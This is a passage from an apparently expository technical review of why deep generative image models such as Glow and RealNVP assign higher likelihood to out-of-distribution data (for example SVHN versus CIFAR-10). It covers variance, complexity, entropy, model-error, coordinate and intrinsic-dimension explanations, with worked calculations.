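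To find the sign of the expression, Nalisnick and colleagues use constant-volume Glow, in which the stretching term is the same for every input. They treat the covariance matrices as diagonal, and the formula reduces to a sum over the three colour channels. The values below use pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and variances summed over all 1,024 positions.

| Colour channel | CIFAR-10 variance | SVHN variance | Difference |
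|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 59.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 68.1 | 53.6 | 14.5 |

SVHN's predicted lead over CIFAR-10 in log-likelihood is (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian and the α's depend on the network's weights. Squares cannot be negative, so the prediction favours SVHN whatever the weights are. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. This would explain why neither early stopping nor averaging several models helped. The variances also predict the order of the scores under Glow trained on ImageNet. Of the datasets they compare, ImageNet has the highest variance, and SVHN has the lowest variance and the highest likelihood.

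Another test of the variance explanation was to grey the images by moving every pixel value towards 128. This raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which fits the entropy explanation equally well. For continuous data, halving every pixel's distance from mid-grey lowers the entropy by exactly 1 bit per dimension. Greying therefore changes variance and entropy together, so this test cannot show which one matters.

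The variance explanation has two problems. The first is its claim that the sign holds for any weights, which depends on setting the second derivatives of the flow f to zero. In constant-volume Glow, each layer shifts some values by an amount that a neural network computes from the others, so these derivatives are generally not zero. The discarded terms can have either sign. Nalisnick and colleagues themselves call the expansion crude.

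The formula also predicts too small a lead for SVHN. If the model is a Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10, and SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 only in having the smaller variances shown in the table, the formula is exact and gives SVHN a lead of about 0.13 bits per dimension. Glow gives SVHN a lead of 1.075 bits per dimension. No Gaussian fitted to the training data could produce a lead that large, because its maximum log-density is only half a nat (0.72 bits) per dimension above the average log-density of its own samples.

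The same limit applies to the latent term of any flow with a standard Gaussian latent distribution, if the latent vectors of the training data lie at the expected distance from the origin. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) found that Glow's latent vectors for CIFAR-10 had lengths close to that distance, which is 55.4, the square root of 3,072. The constant grey image's log-likelihood is 2.875 bits per dimension above the CIFAR-10 average. At most 0.72 of that can come from the latent term, so at least 2.15 must come from the stretching term, which the formula for constant-volume flows leaves out.

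Osada and colleagues similarly argue that the second-order analysis implicitly assumes the latent and stretching terms are about the same across datasets, whereas both differ considerably in their measurements. Smaller variance may help explain why constant-volume Glow reverses the likelihood ranking of the two datasets, but it accounts for little of the reversal in ordinary Glow.

### Image complexity

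Osada and colleagues instead measured complexity, which they define as the length of an image's JPEG2000 file in bits divided by the number of input values. Unlike entropy, complexity can be computed for a single image. No lossless code can have an average length below the entropy, so the average file length over a dataset is another upper bound on the entropy and does not provide the missing lower bound.

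One experiment used two sets of images with controlled complexity. The first was random noise smoothed by averaging over blocks of 1 to 32 pixels, with larger blocks giving simpler images. The second was CIFAR-10 images that were either smoothed or made noisier. Five flows trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on both sets: Glow, constant-volume Glow, iResNet, ResFlow and IDF, which works on whole numbers. In all ten combinations, simpler images had a higher latent density, which in the Gaussian flows means they were closer to the origin. The other part of the log-likelihood, the stretching term, varies in three of the flows, and in those it also rose as complexity fell, on both sets.

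Their explanation starts from a group of similar images. If the images are simple, the group is tightly packed in pixel space. Let L be the most by which the flow stretches distances in that neighbourhood, and consider a ball of radius ε around the group's centre in the latent space. Osada and colleagues derive

(ε²/L²) (1 − probability of the ball) ≤ C₁ exp(complexity)

where C₁ is a constant. If the group is Gaussian, this is essentially Chebyshev's inequality: a tight group that the flow stretches by at most L cannot spread far in latent space, so most of it falls inside the ball. When complexity is low, the right side is small, and the left side can be small in only two ways. The ball can hold a lot of probability, which puts it in a dense part of the latent space, or L can be large, which allows a large stretching term.

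The inequality does not determine which of the two happens, or whether both do. L is also only an upper limit on the stretching term, so that term can be small even when L is large. Osada and colleagues base their claim that both terms rise together on their experiments. They proved the inequality for Gaussian groups and inferred the general form from observations.

Their experiments do not fully separate complexity from variance, because averaging neighbouring pixels also reduces pixel variance. But they do show that simplicity raises the score across quite different flows, which counts against explanations tied to a single architecture. Complexity affected PixelCNN++ much as it affected the constant-volume flows. Lu and colleagues also found that all their base models assigned the lowest density to the same CIFAR-10 training image, which adds a small piece of evidence.

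### Adding noise to house numbers

In the noise experiment from the previous section, Kim and Yoon used Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. As they raised the standard deviation σ from 0.001 to 0.02, the AUROC rose from very low to near 1. They later built a detector on this effect.

The lower bound that they proved, their Theorem 3.1, reads as follows, with Q′ for the noisy data:

E_P[log p_θ(x)] − E_Q′[log p_θ(x)] ≥ (n/2) log(e^(2H[Q]/n) + 2πeσ²) − H[P] − KL(P‖P_θ)

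The proof first drops KL(Q′‖P_θ) from the decomposition, which can only lower the result. It then applies the entropy power inequality, by which e^(2H/n) for a sum of independent variables is at least the sum of e^(2H/n) for each variable. For Gaussian noise, e^(2H/n) is 2πeσ².

We can put numbers into this bound. The last two terms add up to the cross-entropy of the training distribution, which Nalisnick and colleagues measured at 3.464 bits per dimension for their Glow. The entropy of SVHN is unknown but lies between 0 and 2.057. The guaranteed lead of CIFAR-10, in bits per dimension, is then:

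| σ | Noise in grey levels | If SVHN's entropy is 0 | If SVHN's entropy is 2.057 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | −2.92 | −1.36 |
| 0.005 | 1.28 | −1.04 | −0.71 |
| 0.01 | 2.56 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 5.12 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The bound becomes positive at a σ of about 0.01, whichever value we use for SVHN. Kim and Yoon's AUROC gets close to 1 at about the same σ, although the match is only approximate because they trained their own Glow. Above this level, the entropy of the noise is high enough that the noisy images must score lower on average, whatever the value of the divergence. At smaller σ, the entropy is too low to guarantee this, and the divergence may also contribute to any improvement.

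However, the same calculation weakens the experiment as evidence about the original reversal, because nothing in it is specific to house numbers. If we add noise with a σ of 0.02 to CIFAR-10's own test images, the bound guarantees that they too will score lower on average than clean ones. The noise would correct the order for any unfamiliar dataset, whether its high scores came from low entropy or from a poor fit. The experiment therefore shows that enough added entropy lowers the score, but not that low entropy caused the original high scores.

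Kim and Yoon report that removing content from images by collapsing them towards a constant, the opposite of adding noise, makes the reversal worse. This is their reply to the possible objection that noisy images score lower simply because noise destroys their content.

The cross-entropy rises by 13.4 bits per dimension, from 2.389 on clean SVHN to 15.773 on the random pixels scored by Nalisnick and colleagues. The entropy accounts for 5.9 to 8.0 bits of this increase, and the divergence for the other 5.4 to 7.4, or 40% to 56%. Random pixels are a far more extreme case than noise with a σ of 0.02, and the divergence's share could be quite different at low noise levels.

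Kim and Yoon ran another test in which they knew the exact entropy of the unfamiliar data. They used pure Gaussian noise instead of house numbers and tested Glow models trained on different datasets. At any given σ, the noise has the same entropy for every model. The AUROC rose at lower noise levels for the SVHN model than for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, as expected if SVHN has lower entropy. But the CelebA model behaved like the SVHN model, even though Kim and Yoon consider CelebA's entropy comparable to CIFAR-10's. Osada and colleagues likewise could not tell CelebA from CIFAR-10 by file size alone. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy differences alone cannot explain the result and point to KL(Q‖P_θ), which their theorem does not control.

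## How a tiny model error becomes a high score

The claim that even a perfect model can fail depends on Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's assumption that P and Q have the same support. If instead no house number could appear among CIFAR-10 images, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give every house number a raw log-likelihood of minus infinity, which would be enough to detect all of them, however low their entropy. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think this is the case. They therefore attribute the reversal to misestimation, because the trained models put density where there should be none.

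### The case for blaming the model

Zhang and colleagues' main reason is that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, or a handwritten digit from FashionMNIST, even with infinitely many samples. They concede that this assumption is untestable, so they also argue from what would follow if it were false.

If some unfamiliar inputs, drawn from Q, could also have come from the training distribution P, no detector could be perfect. A wrong model could also detect Q better than a perfect model of P. One example is a model whose density is proportional to p(x)/q(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio is the best possible score for telling the two distributions apart, so the wrong model detects Q better than p itself does.

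They also produced such a case with trained networks. They treated a published Glow model of CIFAR-10 as the true distribution P, so its density was known. They then trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 samples from P, stopping after 50 epochs, and used both models to detect CelebA faces. The smaller model fitted samples from P worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the true density, but its AUROC was higher, at 0.98 compared with 0.96. Its errors had lowered the faces' scores more than the scores of samples from P.

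This result about perfect models applies only when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution supports overlap. The same paper proves that a perfect model detects out-of-distribution inputs perfectly if the supports are disjoint.

Neither consequence is a strong reason to reject overlap. Overlap rules out only an error rate of exactly zero. The two Gaussians in the earlier example overlap everywhere, and an input's length still separates them with essentially no error. It is also unsurprising that a wrong model can outperform the correct one, since log p_θ(x) was never the best score for separating P from one particular Q. The argument therefore depends mainly on the first reason, that CIFAR-10 doesn't contain house numbers.

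Zhang and Wischik (2022; a different Zhang) disagree in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. They see nothing paradoxical in the reversal, and illustrate it with a one-dimensional version of the earlier Gaussian example. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) similarly starts from the observation that a model's region of highest density need not be where its samples fall. But a Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so the one-dimensional example assumes the overlap that Zhang and colleagues deny. It proves that a perfect model can reverse the order, but doesn't show whether one would do so on photographs.

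Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that model fit "may indeed be part of the issue", because nobody observes average scores of minus infinity. Finite scores alone don't show that the model is wrong, though, because they would also occur if the supports overlapped. A flow like Glow with a Gaussian latent distribution has a positive density at every point, so it could never return minus infinity. If the supports really are disjoint, every such flow is wrong by construction, and the question is how large the error has to be.

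### How small the error can be

Suppose that P and Q have disjoint supports and that the model is right about P except for one fault. It gives a share ε of its probability to Q:

p_θ(x) = (1 − ε) p(x) + ε q(x)

For an input from P the second term is zero, so log p_θ(x) = log p(x) + log(1 − ε). The model error is therefore −log(1 − ε), which is almost exactly ε nats when ε is small. For an input from Q the first term is zero, so log p_θ(x) = log q(x) + log ε, and KL(Q‖P_θ) is log(1/ε). Putting both into the decomposition gives

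E_Q[log p_θ(x)] − E_P[log p_θ(x)] = H[P] − H[Q] − log((1 − ε)/ε)

The averages are reversed when the right side is positive, which means when

ε/(1 − ε) > exp(−(H[P] − H[Q]))

The divergence is infinite when ε is zero. For any positive ε, it is finite and grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The next table uses an entropy gap of 1,000 nats, which is less than half a bit per dimension for a CIFAR-10-sized image.

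| Stray share ε | Model error (nats) | KL(Q‖P_θ) (nats) | Average lead of the unfamiliar data (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite | minus infinity |
| 10^−500 | 10^−500 | 1,151 | −151 |
| 10^−434 | 10^−434 | 999 | 1 |
| 10^−100 | 10^−100 | 230 | 770 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 995 |

A model that mistakenly puts only about 10^−434 of its probability on Q can still give images from Q high scores. Such a model would generate an image from Q about once in 10^434 samples, which explains how a network can give its highest scores to images of house numbers without ever generating one.

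In this model, the reversal needs both the error and the entropy gap. If there were no error, the unfamiliar data would score minus infinity. The entropy gap allows an error too small to notice to cause the reversal. Without the gap, the right side of the condition would be 1, and the model would have to place more than half of its probability on Q, which anyone looking at its samples would notice.

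The same formula applies if ε is a true probability rather than a model error. Perhaps the people and programs that collected CIFAR-10 would, extremely rarely, have let through a close-up of a house number. A perfect model would reproduce that rate, and it would rank house numbers above ordinary CIFAR-10 images as soon as the rate passed the threshold. So disjoint supports protect a perfect model only if they are exactly disjoint. One house number in 10^434 photographs would remove this protection, and no dataset could show whether that one exists. The two camps disagree about a probability that nobody can measure and that barely affects the detector's behavior.

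Trained networks are not this close to perfect. By the bound in the previous section, Glow's error on CIFAR-10 is at least 2,960 bits per image, whereas the mixture has almost none. If Glow's stray probability had exactly the shape of SVHN, the divergence of at least 1,020 bits would mean a share of at most about 10^−307. But Glow makes many kinds of error, and some may contribute to the reversal directly by lowering the scores of the familiar images. The mixture shows that a better fit to the training data need not fix the problem, because even a tiny remaining error can be enough to cause it.

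### Counting images

Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by counting. Let P, the familiar data, be uniform over one million possible images, and let Q, the unfamiliar data, be uniform over ten thousand others. A perfect model gives each familiar image a probability of 10^−6, a log-likelihood of −13.8155. If 1% of the probability is moved to the unfamiliar images and divided equally, each familiar image drops to 0.99 × 10^−6 and each unfamiliar one receives 0.01/10,000 = 10^−6. Every unfamiliar image now scores higher than every familiar one, although 99% of the model's samples are still familiar images. The model's log-likelihood on familiar data falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8256.

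The smaller Q is, the less the error lowers the familiar log-likelihood. It is −13.8165 with a thousand unfamiliar images and a stray share of 0.001, and −13.8156 with a hundred unfamiliar images and a stray share of 0.0001.

They state the condition for reversal as

ε > (size of Q's support) / (size of P's support + size of Q's support)

which is 1/101 in the main example. This is the entropy condition in different notation. A uniform distribution over N images has an entropy of log N, so the entropy gap here is log 100, or 4.6 nats, and ε/(1 − ε) must exceed 1/100. A paper that blames the model instead of the data thus has an entropy gap at the centre of its own example, under the name of a difference in volume.

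Zhang and colleagues think such differences are plausible for real images because many more pixel combinations make a textured pattern than a smooth one. Their extreme case compares solid-colour images with random noise. There are 256³ solid-colour images at 32 × 32 pixels, so specifying one takes 24 bits, while specifying a noise image takes 24,576. A model of the noise would give solid-colour images higher likelihoods than noise images if it assigned them about 10^−7391 of its probability. CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ much less than this, and nobody has measured their entropies or the sizes of their supports.

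### Why training does not remove it

If a model assigns 1% of its probability to images unlike its training data, its training objective worsens by 0.01 nats per image. Glow's average log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 is around −7,400 nats, and at that size the common 32-bit number format can't represent differences below about 0.0005 nats. A share of 10^−434 therefore doesn't change the computed objective, so gradient descent has no signal for reducing it.

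The direction of the divergence contributes to this. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(P‖P_θ), which becomes infinite if the model gives zero density to something P can produce. If the model gives density to things P cannot produce, the divergence increases only because less probability is left for what P can produce. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect maximum likelihood to favour models that spread probability too widely.

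Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove a more extreme version. For any bounded density, any finite training set and any finite list of other images, there is a second density that matches the first on every training image, and so has the same training likelihood, but is arbitrarily high on the listed images. To construct it, they draw balls around the training images, small enough to hold at most half of the probability together, and leave the density inside them unchanged. They move the remaining probability into tiny balls around the listed images, where the small volume makes the density very high.

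This construction would clearly fail a held-out likelihood test, because it gives zero density to almost every new photograph from P. The mixture is harder to detect, because it lowers log-likelihood by the same tiny amount on test images as on training images.

Checking the trained model does not help much either. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, point out that validation scores come only from samples of P. The entropy of P is also unknown, so nobody can verify after training that KL(P‖P_θ) is close to zero.

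Song and colleagues also give an example in which the model cannot represent the data distribution. Half of the familiar data come from a narrow Gaussian at −1 and half from another at 1, each with variance 0.01. The model is a single Gaussian, and maximum likelihood gives it a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1. Its density is therefore highest at 0, where it is 0.40, and falls to 0.24 at −1 and 1, where the data lie. The true density at 0 is about 8 × 10^−22. The divergence is 1.6 nats in a single dimension, so this error is not tiny, and more training would not reduce it.

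Entropy affects the scores here too. The model fits data drawn from its own distribution, N(0, 1.01), perfectly and fits the training data badly, but both get exactly the same average score because the higher entropy of N(0, 1.01) cancels the better fit. Data concentrated near 0 score higher than the training data. For N(0, 0.01), the difference is 0.49 nats, even though the model fits these data slightly worse than the training data.

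### What draws the stray probability towards simple images

For the detector to fail, the model's stray probability has to fall mostly on images with some structure. If q in the mixture were replaced by a uniform distribution over all 256^3,072 possible CIFAR-sized images, every image outside the support of P would take more than 8 bits per dimension to encode. CIFAR-10 photographs take 3.464 even under Glow, so the detector would work. The stray probability does not have to match SVHN's house numbers closely, because if only a thousandth of it is distributed like SVHN, the extra penalty is at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

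The training objective is nearly indifferent to where this probability goes, so the design of the network largely decides it. Kirichenko and colleagues call such built-in preferences inductive biases and trace them to the layers of RealNVP, a predecessor of Glow. As in Glow, a network in each of these coupling layers uses one half of the values, x_a, to shift and scale the other half, x_b:

new x_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) × exp(s(x_a))

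The stretching term of the log-likelihood is the sum of the s values, so a larger s raises the score. But a larger s also magnifies x_b + t, which pushes the latent vector away from the origin and lowers its Gaussian density. A large s therefore helps only if x_b + t is close to zero, which means −t must predict the missing half well. If one value has prediction error r and the scaled error r exp(s) goes directly into a standard Gaussian, that value contributes s − ½ r² exp(2s) to the log-likelihood, up to a constant. With the best choice of s, this equals −log|r| − ½, so halving the prediction error adds one bit for that value.

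Neighbouring pixels in almost any picture have similar colours, so a network that learns to predict pixels from their neighbours can also do this on pictures unlike its training data. A RealNVP model trained only on FashionMNIST predicted the missing pixels of MNIST digits well, and its scale values (s) were largest on plain backgrounds and patches of one colour.

This still happened when Kirichenko and colleagues hid the neighbouring pixels by making each layer predict the top half of the image from the bottom half, or the reverse. The first layer predicted poorly, but later layers reconstructed the missing half almost perfectly, even for digits, although a network trained on clothing could not infer one half of a digit from the other. The later layers succeeded because the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half and the next layer decodes it, which also works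 on unfamiliar images.

Kirichenko and colleagues changed the ranking by putting a bottleneck of 50 or 10 values in the networks inside the layers. A flow trained on FashionMNIST then gave clothing much higher scores than digits. As the bottleneck narrowed, the digits' scores fell while the clothing's stayed the same. The change helped less for a flow trained on CelebA, which still scored SVHN slightly higher than faces.

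Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, found that local detail accounts for most of the variation in scores. Small Glow models trained on patches of 8 × 8 pixels ranked images almost as the full model did, with correlations above 0.95. They also combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The mixture looks like the image that supplied the phases, but its score had a correlation above 0.8 with the score of the image that supplied the amplitudes and below 0.05 with the score of the image that supplied the phases.

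If local detail common to all photographs sets the score, the choice of training set should hardly affect how a model ranks images. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a large general collection. The scores from any two of these models had a correlation above 0.96. Glow processes an image in three stages, from fine detail to overall shape, and the last stage's contribution to the score had an average correlation of only 0.26 between models. The network therefore contains information specific to its training set, but the earlier stages dominate the total score.

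Their most telling experiment replaced Glow's convolutions, which process local neighbourhoods, with fully connected layers.

| Glow trained on FashionMNIST | Bits per dimension | AUROC against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| Fully connected | 4.8 | 0.81 |

The fully connected model is the better detector even though its model error is larger by 1.9 bits per dimension, or about 1,490 bits per image. H[P] and H[Q] are the same in both rows because the datasets are the same. Therefore, neither the entropy gap nor the size of the model error can by itself determine whether likelihood fails. The two models differ in detection because they assign different densities to digits relative to clothing.

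Another way to remove the influence of local detail is to model features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through EfficientNet, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and fitted RealNVP to the resulting 1,792 feature values. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.060 on pixels to 0.733, and with CelebA it rose from 0.063 to 0.9999. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) examined the hypothesis that the failure is specific to pixels. They fitted a diffusion model to the features of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and used the model's log-likelihood as the score. A model of CIFAR-10 features reached an AUROC of 0.869 against CIFAR-100, and a model of CIFAR-100 features reached 0.731 against CIFAR-10. Schirrmeister and colleagues report 0.517 and 0.492 on these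 pairs for Glow trained on pixels, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

These gains support the idea that pixel models rely on the wrong properties, but they could have other causes. The feature extractors had already been trained on labelled images to recognise objects, so they had information that the pixel models lacked. Replacing pixels with features also changes the entropies of both datasets, so the improvement could come from either term.

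### Training the density down

If misplaced density causes the reversal, training should be able to remove that density and keep the fit to the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this by adding a term to the objective that lowers the log-likelihood of images from one chosen unfamiliar dataset until it falls below a fixed threshold. RealNVP then separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and FashionMNIST from MNIST, whichever dataset in each pair was familiar.

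Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST and MNIST, with five training runs for each objective. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000. The average log-likelihood of clothing fell from −1,550 to −1,562 nats, with standard deviations of 6 and 7 between runs. They report no loss of fit on the clothing. The fit may have worsened slightly, by about 0.02 bits per dimension, but that is trivial next to the change in detection. The architecture can therefore represent a model that fits clothing about equally well and rejects digits, but ordinary training does not find it.

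This training does not help much with datasets other than the one used for it. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA, SVHN still scored about as high as CIFAR-10. When they trained it to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CelebA still scored about as high. A broader set of examples may do better. Kirichenko and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, who trained PixelCNN to assign lower likelihood to 80 Million Tiny Images and found that CIFAR-10 then scored above every other benchmark dataset they tried. The method still needs examples of unfamiliar data, which a generative model was supposed to make unnecessary.

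The experiment also doesn't prove that the original density was an error. In the earlier Gaussian example, we could delete all of the perfect model's density within a distance of 40 from the origin and rescale the rest. The altered model would be wrong, but it would detect the narrow distribution Q almost perfectly, since nearly every vector from Q has a length close to 27.7. The deleted region holds less than 10^−115 of the familiar probability, so the log-likelihood of familiar data would not measurably change, and no test on that data could distinguish the altered model from the true distribution.

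## Coordinates, dimension and data on thin surfaces

Without altering a model, we can change how it ranks continuous data by describing the same inputs in different coordinates. This is true even of a perfect model.

### The same data in other coordinates

Let z = f(x) be a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. By the change-of-variables formula given earlier for flows, the density at each point is divided by |det ∂f/∂x|, the factor by which f stretches volume there. The entropy H[Q] therefore rises by the average of log |det ∂f/∂x| over Q. The divergence KL(Q‖P_θ) stays the same, because q and p_θ are divided by the same factor at each point, and it cancels in log q − log p_θ.

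Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1 metre, and Q is uniform between 0 and 0.5 metres. The entropy of Q is −0.69 nats in metres and 3.91 nats in centimetres. The divergence KL(Q‖P) is 0.69 nats in both units, and so is the entropy gap, because the change of units adds log 100 to both entropies. Rescaling all inputs shifts every score by the same amount, so it makes no difference to a detector.

A nonlinear map can change the order because it stretches some regions more than others. Let P have density 2x between 0 and 1, let Q be uniform on the same interval, and let the model be P. The table describes the same data in three coordinate systems, with entropies and divergences in nats.

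| Coordinate | Density at x = 0.25 | Density at x = 0.75 | H[P] | H[Q] | KL(Q‖P) | Average lead of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 1.50 | −0.193 | 0 | 0.307 | 0.5 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.307 | 0.307 | 0 |
| x³ | 2.67 | 0.89 | −0.095 | −0.901 | 0.307 | −0.5 |

In the coordinate x, the familiar data score higher on average. In x², every input has the same score. In x³, the order of the two points' scores is reversed, and so is the order of the averages. P has the lower entropy in x and Q has the lower entropy in x³, so for continuous data it makes no sense to call one distribution simpler without naming the coordinates.

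With whole-number pixels, by contrast, an invertible relabelling of the finite set of possible images leaves every probability unchanged, and therefore the entropy too. The image entropies bounded earlier are for whole-number pixels, so they don't depend on the choice of coordinates once the camera and file format have fixed the pixel levels.

### Perfect models and arbitrary rankings

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn coordinate dependence into a general objection to density-based anomaly detection. A perfect classifier should give an object the same label whether its photograph is stored as a bitmap or in some other invertible encoding. They propose that an anomaly detector with unlimited data and model capacity should likewise flag the same inputs after any continuous invertible change of representation, a principle that a threshold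 on density violates.

Their first construction replaces each coordinate by its cumulative probability given the coordinates before it. This turns any distribution with a positive density on a convex region into a uniform distribution on a cube, where all inputs have the same density. The coordinate x² in the table is an example.

They then show that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. Choose a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. Leave every coordinate alone except the last, x_D, and replace that one with

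∫ from 0 to x_D of p(x_1, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x_1, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt

This map stretches volume by p/s, so the density in the new coordinates is p divided by p/s, which equals the chosen score s. Choosing s(x) = 2/(3x) gives the coordinate x³.

A change of coordinates can alter the densities of individual points even when the distribution must stay a standard one, such as a Gaussian. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that leaves the distribution unchanged but exchanges the densities of any two points. They first make the distribution uniform, then rotate a disc centred midway between the points. The rotation is half a turn at the points' distance from the centre and falls to zero at the edge, so the points trade places and the distribution stays uniform. Undoing the first step restores the original distribution. Knowing that a flow's latent vectors follow a standard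 Gaussian is therefore not enough to determine which inputs ought to lie near its centre.

Such maps would have to be chosen deliberately, so Le Lan and Dinh also give an example with ordinary colour values. They draw 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them near-black shades from a cube of side 10 in colour space. About one pixel in a thousand is white and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, each drawn from a cube of side 1. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but the black shades occupy a thousand times more volume, so black and white have the same density, about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001, so a perfect density model that flags low-density pixels would flag only the grey. The example is weaker evidence against density-based detection than it looks, because the grey really is ten times rarer than the white, and calling white the anomaly relies on human vision.

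The objection is limited if the supports are disjoint, as Zhang and colleagues assume, because no smooth change of coordinates can then give a point outside the support of P a higher density than a point P can produce. The outside point has zero density, and dividing zero by a positive stretching factor still gives zero. Le Lan and Dinh instead assume a positive density everywhere. They argue that trained models spread probability over the whole input space, and that even the slightest Gaussian noise would make the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap.

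The argument from noise is weak. The uniform noise usually added to pixels keeps each value inside its grey level's cell, so disjoint sets of images stay disjoint. Gaussian noise makes the sets overlap, but too little to matter in pixel coordinates. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and a house number differs from every CIFAR-10 photograph by at least 20 levels per value (root mean square). Under a perfect model of the noisy photographs, this distance lowers the house number's log-density by at least 614,400 nats. The entropy of the clean photographs is at most about 5,300 nats, far too little to offset that. The argument from trained models is stronger, because a flow with a Gaussian latent distribution has positive density everywhere, so a change of coordinates can reorder its scores.

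Järve and colleagues prove that likelihood is the optimal score if the out-of-distribution data are uniformly distributed. Whether data are uniform depends on the coordinates too. In the example above, Q is uniform in x, so the density in x is the best possible score for detecting it, while the density in x³ ranks every pair of points in the opposite order. Using raw density is therefore like assuming that the out-of-distribution data are uniform in whatever coordinates the data came in. A ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because the stretching factor cancels.

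### When the data have no density

The decomposition also assumes that Q has a density. According to the manifold hypothesis, high-dimensional data such as images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are input values. For example, each point on a circle in the plane has two coordinates, but the data near it vary in only one direction, so the local intrinsic dimension is 1. Because a circle has no area, a density over the plane would give it zero probability. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that their decomposition does not apply directly to models defined on such surfaces.

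To see what goes wrong, give the surface a small thickness. Let Q be a Gaussian in n dimensions with standard deviation 1 in k directions and δ in the other n − k. Its entropy is

H[Q] = (n/2) log(2πe) − (n − k) log(1/δ)

As δ shrinks, the entropy falls without bound. The divergence from a fixed Gaussian model, such as N(0, I), rises at the same rate, and their sum, the cross-entropy, converges to a finite value. In the limit, the average score is still well defined, but it can't be split into entropy and divergence because both are infinite.

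For surfaces that are thin but have some thickness, data with lower intrinsic dimension have lower entropy. If P varies in k_P directions and Q in k_Q, with the same thickness δ, the entropy gap is (k_P − k_Q) log(1/δ), which grows as the surfaces become thinner.

Kim and colleagues cite nearest-neighbour estimates of 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 images and 19 for SVHN, or 11 and 7 with a different estimator. A straight line through the space of CIFAR-sized images crosses at most 3,072 × 255 boundaries between pixel levels, so each extra straight direction can add at most about 20 bits of entropy. Seven extra directions would add at most about 140 bits, but SVHN's average lead under Glow is about 3,300 bits. This calculation is rough, because curved surfaces can hold more entropy and these estimators come out too low when the true dimension is large. Still, a difference of seven dimensions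 does not explain the lead by itself.

An injective flow deals with the missing density by modelling the surface directly. It maps a low-dimensional latent vector to a surface in the full space and measures density per unit of area on that surface. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem conjecture that injective flows may be less sensitive to entropy, citing earlier work by Caterini and others in which such flows trained on FashionMNIST correctly gave MNIST lower likelihoods. But data on a surface still have an entropy, measured relative to area, and the same decomposition holds for any Q on the model's surface. An input off the surface has no density under the model, so a detector must first project it onto the surface or score its distance separately. The result covers one pair of datasets and doesn't show which of these differences from an ordinary flow helped.

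### Combining likelihood with intrinsic dimension

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) keep the ordinary model and also measure intrinsic dimension. They agree with Zhang and colleagues that familiar and unfamiliar images probably don't overlap. Their explanation of the paradox is that a model can assign a thin region very high density but almost no probability.

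They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar one is wide in two directions, with standard deviation σ, and thin in the third, with standard deviation ε. The unfamiliar one is wide in only one direction and has a tiny share δ of the probability. Its peak is higher whenever ε is smaller than σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the unfamiliar peak is 100 times as high, yet only one sample in a million comes from it. The peak is higher because the entropy gap, log(σ/ε) or 18.4 nats, exceeds the 13.8-nat penalty for the small share. This is the same mechanism as the stray probability in the previous section.

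Dimension matters because doubling the radius of a small ball on a k-dimensional surface multiplies the probability inside it by about 2^k. If k is low, the density at a point can be high even when there is little probability nearby. This would also explain why reversals occur in one direction only. If the unfamiliar data varied in more directions than the training data, a high density over them would give them so much probability that the model would generate them, which it doesn't.

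Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the explanation because likelihood also fails on images that the model itself generates. A flow trained on FashionMNIST gave its own samples notably lower likelihoods than MNIST digits. Every model is a perfect model of its own samples, and by the decomposition, a perfect model can give other data a higher average log-likelihood only if that data has lower entropy. The digits must therefore have lower entropy than the flow's samples, which causes the reversal without any model error. But this does not rule out model error in the original comparison, because the flow's samples may have more entropy than real pictures of clothing, and the flow gives positive density to digits whether or not the true distribution does.

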